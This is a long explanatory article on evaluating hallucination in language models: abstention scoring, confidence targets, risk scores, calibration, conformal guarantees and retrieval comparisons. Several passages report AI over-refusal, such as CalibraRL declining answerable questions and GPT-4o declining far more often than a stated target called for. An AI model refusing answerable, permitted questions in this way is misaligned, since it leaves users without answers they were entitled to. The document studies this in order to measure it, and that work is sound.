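Two older results show that the hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and Grok 4 had one of 64%, but Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, compared with 39% for Grok 4. Haiku declined far more often, but combining the figures shows that about 58% of its fully right or wrong answers were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's.

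Jackson and colleagues note that refusing every question would have earned a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. The best score at the time was 4.8, so this weakness matters less for models that now score in the sixties. The scoring also doesn't match the prompt, which asks for confident answers without saying how confident. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A model that took the prompt to mean 90% confidence would therefore lose points by declining questions it would probably get right.

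### Whether models obey a stated rule

Telling a model the penalty is only useful if the model acts on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 12 versions of four small open models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered the same 500 factual questions with the rule of Kalai and colleagues set to different targets. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of questions that the models declined:

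| Prompt | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but raising the target did not make the models decline more, and with the rule alone they declined slightly less. Anyone who tested only the 75% target with the added line might have concluded that the models were following the rule carefully.

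Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that had fixed beliefs and followed the rule would never decline a question at one target and then answer it at a stricter one. Such reversals affected an average of 13.5% of questions across five targets, and 40% for one model version.

To test whether the models lacked a good estimate of their own chances rather than an understanding of the rule, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. This is strong evidence that the models needed more than better estimates, although two of the model families gave about as much weight to their own judgement of the answer as to the stated probability.

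Larger models do better. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the target rose, though not enough to avoid negative scores at the stricter targets. Moon also cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models responded to the target but did not match it. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the target was only 10%. An evaluator should run the same questions at several targets and check that coverage falls as the target rises, because a high refusal rate at one target may just reflect the wording of the prompt.

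### Training a system to decline

One way around the problem is to have separate software apply the target. The model answers every question, and the software shows an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the target. At a 50% target, Moon's version of this showed 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. When the models decided for themselves, with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. The software scored about 0.18 points per question and the models about 0.05, because the models had declined many questions worth answering.

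Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with training the answering model itself. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and trained a separate copy of it on 8,000 answers to trivia questions to judge whether an answer was right. The baseline was the original model's judgement of each answer, adjusted on labelled examples to make its probabilities realistic.

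On 2,000 new trivia questions, the trained judge raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine targets of 65% and 85%. At 85%, the baseline showed only two answers in total, which accounts for most of the difference in coverage. The result at 65% is easier to interpret because both methods showed about 40% of the answers. There, the trained judge lowered selective error from 23.0% to 16.2%, so it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones and didn't just show fewer answers.

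Training the answering model with rewards and penalties gave no clear result. Terven and colleagues tried three changes to the training, and each helped in some runs and hurt in others. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. They identify an obstacle that arises when all the responses are attempts to answer. A higher penalty rate then lowers all the rewards by the same amount in their scoring scheme, so the model learns nothing from the comparison about when to decline.

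Moon tried a different method, training a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at targets of 50% and 90%, and had mixed results. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at an easier target of 30%, which it had not seen in training. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 90% of questions at a 75% target, up from 1%. In a single run, training on four targets fixed the problem with the easier target but not the one with the added sentence. Developers who train a model to decline should therefore test it with the exact instructions it will receive in use.

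Even a good separate judge may not work on new kinds of questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the judge built by Terven and colleagues let through 9.5% of answers, and 43% of those were wrong. It beat the baseline but scored slightly below a system that always declined. Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct, because the grader accepted only exact matches with listed answers. A review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 such mistakes. Correcting them brought the NQ-Open score closer to zero but not above it. Moon saw the same difficulty with new questions when software tuned on one set of trivia questions judged answers from another.

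### When the documents lack the answer

Whether a RAG system should decline to answer depends partly on what its search step found. Kalai and colleagues note that some questions have no available answer, however well a system searches. In other cases, the answer exists but the search missed it. The model is then right to decline, but the system as a whole has failed, and the developer needs to fix the search.

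Measuring this properly requires questions that someone has sorted according to whether the documents contain the answer. Two rates then cover the two ways to fail:

missed abstention = unanswerable questions that the system answers ÷ all unanswerable questions

over-refusal = answerable questions that the system declines ÷ all answerable questions

Suppose customers ask the shop's refund assistant 100 questions, and the policy contains the answers to 80 of them. The assistant answers 5 of the other 20, so its missed abstention rate is 25%. It also declines 8 of the 80 answerable questions, so its over-refusal rate is 10%. The fabrication rate in the RIKER benchmark is a missed abstention rate, and an assistant could reduce it to zero by refusing every question, but its over-refusal rate would then be 100%.

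Both rates depend on whether the source supports an answer, so a true answer that the policy does not contain, such as the one about five working days, still counts as a missed abstention.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, trained two small models to decline when the retrieved passages were not enough for a reliable answer. Every method they compared received the same five Wikipedia passages for each question. Here is what three versions of Llama 3 8B did on Natural Questions, another set of search-engine questions, calculated from the published scores:

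| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong: 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL: 1 if correct, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL: also adjusts for confidence and for success on other attempts | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards almost never declined, as the theory predicts. CalibraRL cut wrong answers by 38 percentage points but also cut correct answers by 23 points. Since it answered only 38.6% of the questions, it must have declined at least 11% that the right-or-wrong model got right with the same passages. The right-or-wrong model may have guessed some of those by luck, but CalibraRL probably declined others needlessly.

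Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs of over-refusal in the original model, before training. They sampled more responses to each question it had declined. For many of these questions, most of the new answers were wrong, but for some, more than half were right, and for a few, nearly all were. Any developer can easily run the same check on questions with known answers.

One of the paper's main measures, "truthfulness", counts both correct answers and refusals as successes. CalibraRL scored 87.9% on it, but a system that refused every question would score 100%. The experiment did not separate questions by whether the passages contained the answer, and it marked responses against reference answers. A model could therefore be marked correct for recalling a fact that none of the passages supported. The results show that training can reduce false answers while also reducing correct ones,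 but they don't include a missed abstention rate for questions whose answers were not in the passages.

### Where the penalty should come from

The choice of penalty can decide which system wins. In the Natural Questions results, TruthRL scores higher than CalibraRL with no penalty. The two are almost level with a penalty of 1, and CalibraRL is ahead with a penalty of 3, although both then score below zero.

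Kalai and colleagues accept that their targets are somewhat arbitrary. They think the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does much less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the target, so that every model at least faces the same known rule.

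That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but someone choosing a system for a particular job can base the penalty on the estimated cost of errors. Suppose that when the shop's assistant declines, the customer asks a member of staff, so a correct answer saves the shop £2 of staff time. If a wrong answer about refunds costs £8 in postage and complaints, it costs four times what a correct answer saves, so the penalty should be 4 and the target 80%. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs £1, the penalty should be 0.5 and the target 33%. In general, if a correct answer is worth *B* more than declining and an error costs *H* more than declining, the penalty is *H* ÷ *B* and the target is *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

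Such estimates will be rough, and errors on the same topic can have very different consequences. The shop should therefore try a range of penalties, say from 2 to 8, and see whether the same system stays ahead. It should also test the assistant with the instructions it will actually use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely state a confidence target, so results from tests that state one may not hold in practice.

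Readers can easily calculate a score for any penalty if evaluators publish the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers instead of a single score. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of answers right and roughly 12% wrong, which gives a net score of about 67 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, 43 with a penalty of 3 and −29 with a penalty of 9. A user for whom errors are harmful enough to justify a penalty of 9 would need the model to decline more often.

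## Risk scores that predict errors without checking them

Software that decides whether to show an answer needs an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. The correct answer is rarely available at that point, so developers infer the risk from the model's behaviour. The studies below mostly count false answers as hallucinations, whether or not a source supports them.

### Agreement between repeated answers

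The simplest approach assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but make up different details each time it guesses. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. GPT-3 wrote 20 more versions of each passage, and ChatGPT judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's risk score is the share of versions that do not support it, so a sentence unsupported by 15 of the 20 scores 0.75.

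Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method's average precision (the share of flagged sentences that had errors, averaged across cut-offs) was 93%, compared with 88% for the best score based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to its own words and 73% for a random ordering. Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so that the method checked the sentences against a source instead of predicting errors. The correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

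Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of agreement that works on meanings. Their method samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. The formula is

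semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c* and the sum covers every meaning found. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, *P*(*c*) is the share of sampled answers with that meaning. Suppose a model answers five times when asked what the drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C.

| Five sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
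|---|---|---|
| Five different answers | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.61 |
| G12C three times, G12D once, G12V once | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) | 0.95 |
| G12C five times | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| G12D five times | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one model is right every time and the other is wrong every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses a similar case of five matching wrong answers to argue for a different measure.

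Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated each wording as a separate answer. Grouping by meaning can go wrong, as when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as conflicting answers and flagged a correct reply. Farquhar and colleagues say the method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and acknowledge that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

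### Stated confidence and internal activity

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. Kim and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The models often gave high confidence to wrong answers and gave figures near zero almost only when they declined to answer, so the number added little to what the reply already made clear. A related method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model gives to the word "True" as the confidence score.

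Other methods use a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activity accompany wrong answers. Probes need little compute, but they require access to the model's internals, and Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on question sets it had not been trained on. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, which avoids the compute needed for repeated sampling. On Llama-2-7B, these probes beat those trained on correctness but not methods that use ten times as much compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the compute needed for sampling with a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy.

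| Signal | What it assumes | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | Made-up details change each time | Errors that the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | The stated figure tracks accuracy | Errors stated with confidence |
| P(True) | The model can recognise its own errors | Errors that it accepts on review |
| Probe | New errors produce the same activity as past ones | Errors unlike those in the training examples |

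### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much repeated errors matter. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Then they tested each method on two sets of answers, one in which all the errors were self-consistent and one in which they all varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

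| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost automatically from how the errors were selected, because answers that all agree have an entropy of about zero. The drop in the other methods is more informative, since it suggests that repeated errors look more like correct answers even in the model's internal activity.

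The last row comes from showing the answer to a different model and training a second probe on that model's activity. This helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the same question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, checking whether a model's answers agree will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. The models are from 2024, however, so current models may not follow this pattern.

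A model can repeat an error even when it is able to answer the question correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong after a harmless change to the prompt. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. Some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but much worse on these high-certainty errors.

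### Ranking and calibration

A risk score can do two separate jobs. It can rank answers, so that wrong ones tend to score higher than right ones, and it can predict how many are wrong. AUROC measures only the ranking, counting each tie between a wrong answer and a right one as half a success. Calibration error measures the second job. The evaluator groups answers with similar scores and calculates

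calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |predicted risk − observed error rate|

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 220 are wrong, and a score puts them in three groups:

| Answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Original score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 300 | 90 | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Predicted errors | | | 220 | 110 |
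| AUROC | | | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Calibration error | | | 0 | 11 points |

Halving every score doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays at 0.74. But the predicted number of errors falls from 220 to 110, half the true number. A vendor could report the average of the halved scores as an 11% hallucination rate and cite the AUROC as evidence that the score works, even though the real rate is 22%. An average risk score can be treated as a hallucination rate only after someone has compared the scores with labelled outcomes.

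Developers can use such labels to recalibrate a score. Terven and colleagues did this for P(True) by fitting a scale and a shift to 500 labelled answers. This can correct the predicted number of errors but normally doesn't change how the answers are ranked. The 500 labels already provide an estimate of the error rate, so the score only adds information about which unlabelled answers are likely to be wrong.

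The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate errors from correct answers, so, as Terven and colleagues point out, a better score doesn't by itself show that calibration has improved.

### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues argue that risk scores appear more useful than they are because researchers count admissions of doubt as hallucinations. In a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 23 said the two should be separated, but only four said their own work had done so.

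To separate them, Kim and colleagues use a re-elicitation test. They put the same question to the model in up to 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and five settings for how randomly it picks words. The variants are meant to add no hints. If the model's original answer was wrong, the question gets one of these labels:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one variant produces the right answer. The name comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often reply "two", although they know that it was Noah.
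- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variant produces the right answer, but the model hedges or declines at least once.
- **Confabulation:** every variant produces a wrong answer without a hedge.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations under this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for answers that change at random. A model that alternates between G12C and G12D confabulates in their sense, but under the re-elicitation test its wrong answer is a semantic illusion.

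Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions answered from memory. The methods received only the original question. The table shows the average results of the seven detectors that estimate uncertainty. For the results in the second half of the table, one of the labelling instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know".

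| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No invitation:* share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average risk score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| *With invitation:* share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average risk score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

In both conditions, the detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can get a good result by flagging cases that are not hallucinations. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points.

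The conclusion also goes further than the experiment allows, because each label applies to a question, not to the reply that a detector assessed. One hedge on any variant is enough for the "expressed uncertainty" label, even if the original reply was a confident error. Adding an invitation to admit doubt moved nearly a third of the wrong answers into this group, apparently without changing the original replies. Detectors that flagged those replies were often right. The experiment better supports the finding that detectors do badly on errors that a model keeps making despite the invitation, since they missed half of these.

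Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that use the wording of the output were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding confabulations. Methods that use the model's internal activity found the most confabulations.

Correcting errors was harder than detecting them. Without the invitation, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend rephrasing a question before adding documents. They found that about ten paraphrases give stable labels. But a right answer to one paraphrase is weak evidence that the model knows the fact. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer, and some of those answers could have been lucky guesses.

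### Claims with and without support in the retrieved text

In a RAG system, the model's confidence depends partly on the passages it has just read, and these may be wrong. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore estimate risk differently for claims that the passages support and claims that they do not. Their method, FRANQ, predicts whether a claim is true of the world:

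*P*(true) = *P*(supported) × *P*(true if supported) + *P*(unsupported) × *P*(true if unsupported)

For example, the refund reply's claim about five working days is true but absent from the policy. Suppose the chance that the policy supports it is 10%, and the chance that it is true is 95% if supported and 70% if not. Then *P*(true) is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7, or about 73%, and the risk of error is about 27%. A risk score based only on support would be 90%.

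FRANQ uses a small trained model to estimate the chance that the passages support a claim. For long answers, it scores supported claims by the probability that the language model gave to their words. It scores unsupported claims by the probability that the language model gives to the same words without the passages, since these claims presumably came from the model's memory. FRANQ then calibrates the two scores separately, using labelled claims of each kind.

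FRANQ's gains over simpler methods were modest. On short answers, averaged over four question sets, it had the highest average precision at finding false answers with all four models, but on Llama 3B its lead was only 63.1% to 62.9%. On long answers, the main version of FRANQ came first with two of the four models. Its average precision was between 8% and 17%, so most of the claims it flagged were true. Labelling errors may explain part of this low precision. GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims, and people reviewed only those it had marked as false or unverifiable. In a validation test, about 10% of its "true" labels were wrong, so some false claims in the data were probably still labelled true.

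Fadeeva and colleagues also rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include false facts. FRANQ's average precision was then 81%, compared with 66% for the support score alone, which treats a false claim as safe if a false passage supports it. Scoring even supported claims with the passages removed worked best in this test, but a developer would have reason to choose that setting only if they already suspected that the documents were wrong.

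### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off for a score and attach a guarantee to the result. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applies them to written answers, removing claims whose confidence scores fall below the cut-off. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled answers and wants at least a 90% chance that everything left in a new answer is true. For each labelled answer, software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. It then applies the 90th lowest of these 99 cut-offs to new answers.

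This relies on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new question could equally well have been any of the labelled ones. The cut-off that the new answer needs is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen cut-off. With *n* labelled answers and an allowed failure rate of α, the software uses the cut-off ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounded up.

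The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score removes many true claims along with the false ones. An answer with every claim removed counts as a success because it contains no false claims. If half of all answers end up empty, a 90% guarantee allows up to one in five of the remaining answers to contain an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that empty answers made the method much less useful when the guarantee was set high. They recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and how many of those are free of errors.

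The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions were of a rarer kind, a 90% guarantee would still hold with error-free answers to 95% of the common questions but only 45% of the rarer ones. It relies on the labels to determine what is true. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano for their labels, after comparing it with human judgements.

The assumption about future cases is hard to meet in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee was not robust when new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the material included distractors. Their experiments also assumed a perfect search step, which real systems lack. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a conformal method to choose which retrieved passages to keep. The method improved answers by up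 to 6% on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the search step is set up. The method in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also requires recalibration when the cases change. A shop that calibrated its assistant on questions about refunds would need to label questions about repairs before relying on the guarantee for them.

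### What risk scores are good for

Risk scores still have a practical advantage over checks because they are available when a user is waiting and nobody has a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the scores to withhold an answer, warn the user or trigger a search for better evidence. A developer can use a confidence target to set the cut-off for withholding answers.

Risk scores are also quick to compute. In the tests of FRANQ, Llama 3B took an average of 2.2 seconds to answer a short question. Scoring the answer by its word probabilities took less than a tenth of a second more, and FRANQ took 1.7 seconds. Sampling methods need more computation, but they don't always need many samples. With four extra versions of each passage instead of 20, SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. By comparison, people needed several minutes to review each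 agent run in the audit of industrial workflows.

Because human review is so much slower, a risk score may be most useful for deciding which answers people read first. In the example with 1,000 answers, reviewers who read the 100 highest-risk answers would find 70 errors, compared with about 22 if they read 100 at random. If they read the top 400, they would find 160 of the 220 errors. They would read the same answers using the halved score, because it ranks them in the same order.

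The 600 answers with the lowest scores contain the other 60 errors, and repeated errors are especially likely to receive low scores. If reviewers never read these answers, they won't notice if the error rate there rises from 10% to 20%. They should also read a random sample of the low-risk answers, which provides some of the labels needed to test whether the score predicts errors in use.

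## Comparing systems with and without retrieval, search and other components

Evaluators can use labelled answers to test claims about a system's design as well as risk scores. If a vendor says a product is reliable because it retrieves documents, an evaluator can run it with and without retrieval and compare the error counts. Outsiders can rarely switch off part of a commercial product, so the best-known test of such claims compared whole products.

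### Legal research tools

American lawyers look up cases and statutes mainly through LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. In 2023 and early 2024, the two companies launched AI assistants that use RAG to answer questions from their databases. A Thomson Reuters executive said RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found no evidence published with these claims, so they tested three of the products and GPT-4.

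Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight by blocking somebody's solar panels. They registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick questions the products got wrong.

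They labelled the answers by hand for both truth and citations. These are their labels for possible answers to whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing the case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing an unrelated case | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
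| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

A hallucination here is therefore either a false statement or a false claim that a source supports something. The standard for citations is stricter than source support alone because the cited document must also be the law that applies, so an answer that accurately reports a ruling from the wrong state would fail. A fourth labeller, who saw only the written criteria, agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

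| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without retrieval. But direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their advantage seems to have come from giving fewer direct answers. Ask Practical Law AI failed to answer most often because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

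Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and equally likely in every word, shortening Westlaw's answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would lower its hallucination rate from 33% to roughly 22%. Length therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the gap.

Lexis+ AI did link to real documents, so LexisNexis's claim about citations is true in a narrow sense. But when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it described a real case decided by another judge. It also said that sleeping on state land without permission is a crime in Missouri, citing the decision that struck down that law. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the cited decision to notice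 them.

The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the products on sale now. The examples are still useful because they show which error a link to a real document rules out and which errors can still occur.

### Changing one thing at a time

The comparison with GPT-4 can't show how much retrieval contributed. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but the vendors wrote the instructions for their own products, while Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate. A proper comparison keeps the model, questions, instructions and checker the same and changes only the component being tested.

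Suppose the shop's assistant answers the same 200 questions with its search step off and then on:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 162 | 8 |
| Wrong without search | 18 | 12 |

Search lowered the error rate from 15% (30 wrong answers) to 10% (20 wrong). It corrected 18 wrong answers but made 8 correct ones wrong, which readers could not tell from the two rates alone. Those 8 are worth reading because they may have a common cause, such as an out-of-date document.

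If *f* is the number of answers fixed, *s* the number spoiled and *n* the number of questions, the reduction is (*f* − *s*)/*n*, and its 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*f* + *s* − (*f* − *s*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*

Here the reduction is 5 points, plus or minus 4.9. Testing the two versions on separate sets of 200 questions would give a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so using the same questions for both makes the comparison more precise without extra testing.

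Some answers will change between runs even if the search step stays the same, because most models generate text partly at random. Running the assistant twice with search off shows how many. The evaluator should also count refusals. Search tends to make answers longer, so the evaluator should test the checker on answers produced with and without it.

A result for one model may not hold for another. The Jev component helped one model with spreadsheets and hurt five others. In DELEGATE-52, the four GPT models that got file tools did slightly worse with them.

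### Web search and citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, compared two models with and without web search. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers. Outside coding, answers must cite sources for their factual claims.

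A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then picks out claims with citations and searches for the cited sources online. It can open full web pages and PDFs, whereas SAFE, the older method that checks claims with Google, uses only the short extracts in the search results. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrongly described its questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

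For code, the judge checks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. It marks whole answers instead of individual claims, so the averages below combine per-answer and per-claim rates. GPT-5.2 ran in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
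| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the hallucination rate for both models overall and in six of the eight comparisons. The rate rose in the other two, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and 3.3 points for Opus on coding, but both increases could easily be due to chance. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims per model on legal cases and 600 answers on coding, which gives margins of error of about 3.4 and 5 points even if the errors are independent. The two increases are therefore not good evidence that search made either model worse, although it brought no measurable benefit in those comparisons.

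The size of the improvement depends partly on the requirement to cite sources. A model without search has to recall the title and details of each source from memory, which few users would ask it to do. Many of the claims that failed may also have been true, since the test measures whether the cited source supports them. For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two ways a claim can fail:

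| | Wrong or invented source | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus, but it reduced unsupported content by only 30% for GPT-5.2, compared with 65% for Opus. Fan and colleagues think the kind of source explains the difference. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a link, and Opus cited more encyclopedias. A model can therefore do better on this test by choosing sources that are easier to open, even if they are less authoritative.

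The judge may have made errors. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about content, but that check covered only ten answers, all to research questions. It also reads no more than about 1,500 words of evidence per claim, so it could miss a detail deep in a long paper.

Systems with search do much better on short questions with a single answer. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. GPT-5 scored 49% from memory in tests by Kalai and colleagues, although the settings were not identical. A vendor could truthfully cite the SimpleQA result for an assistant that mostly writes long answers with citations, even though the error rate on those answers may be many times higher.

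Tests that ask only one question can also miss errors that carry over from one answer to the next. In the three areas that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

Fan and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which vendors also promote as a way to improve reliability. On legal cases without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at its three settings. Across the four areas, the reasoning version of DeepSeek did no better than the ordinary one, at 76.8% against 75.8%. Someone who tested only GPT-5.2 at two settings could have concluded that more reasoning helps or that it hurts, depending on which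 two they chose.

### Pages with the answer removed

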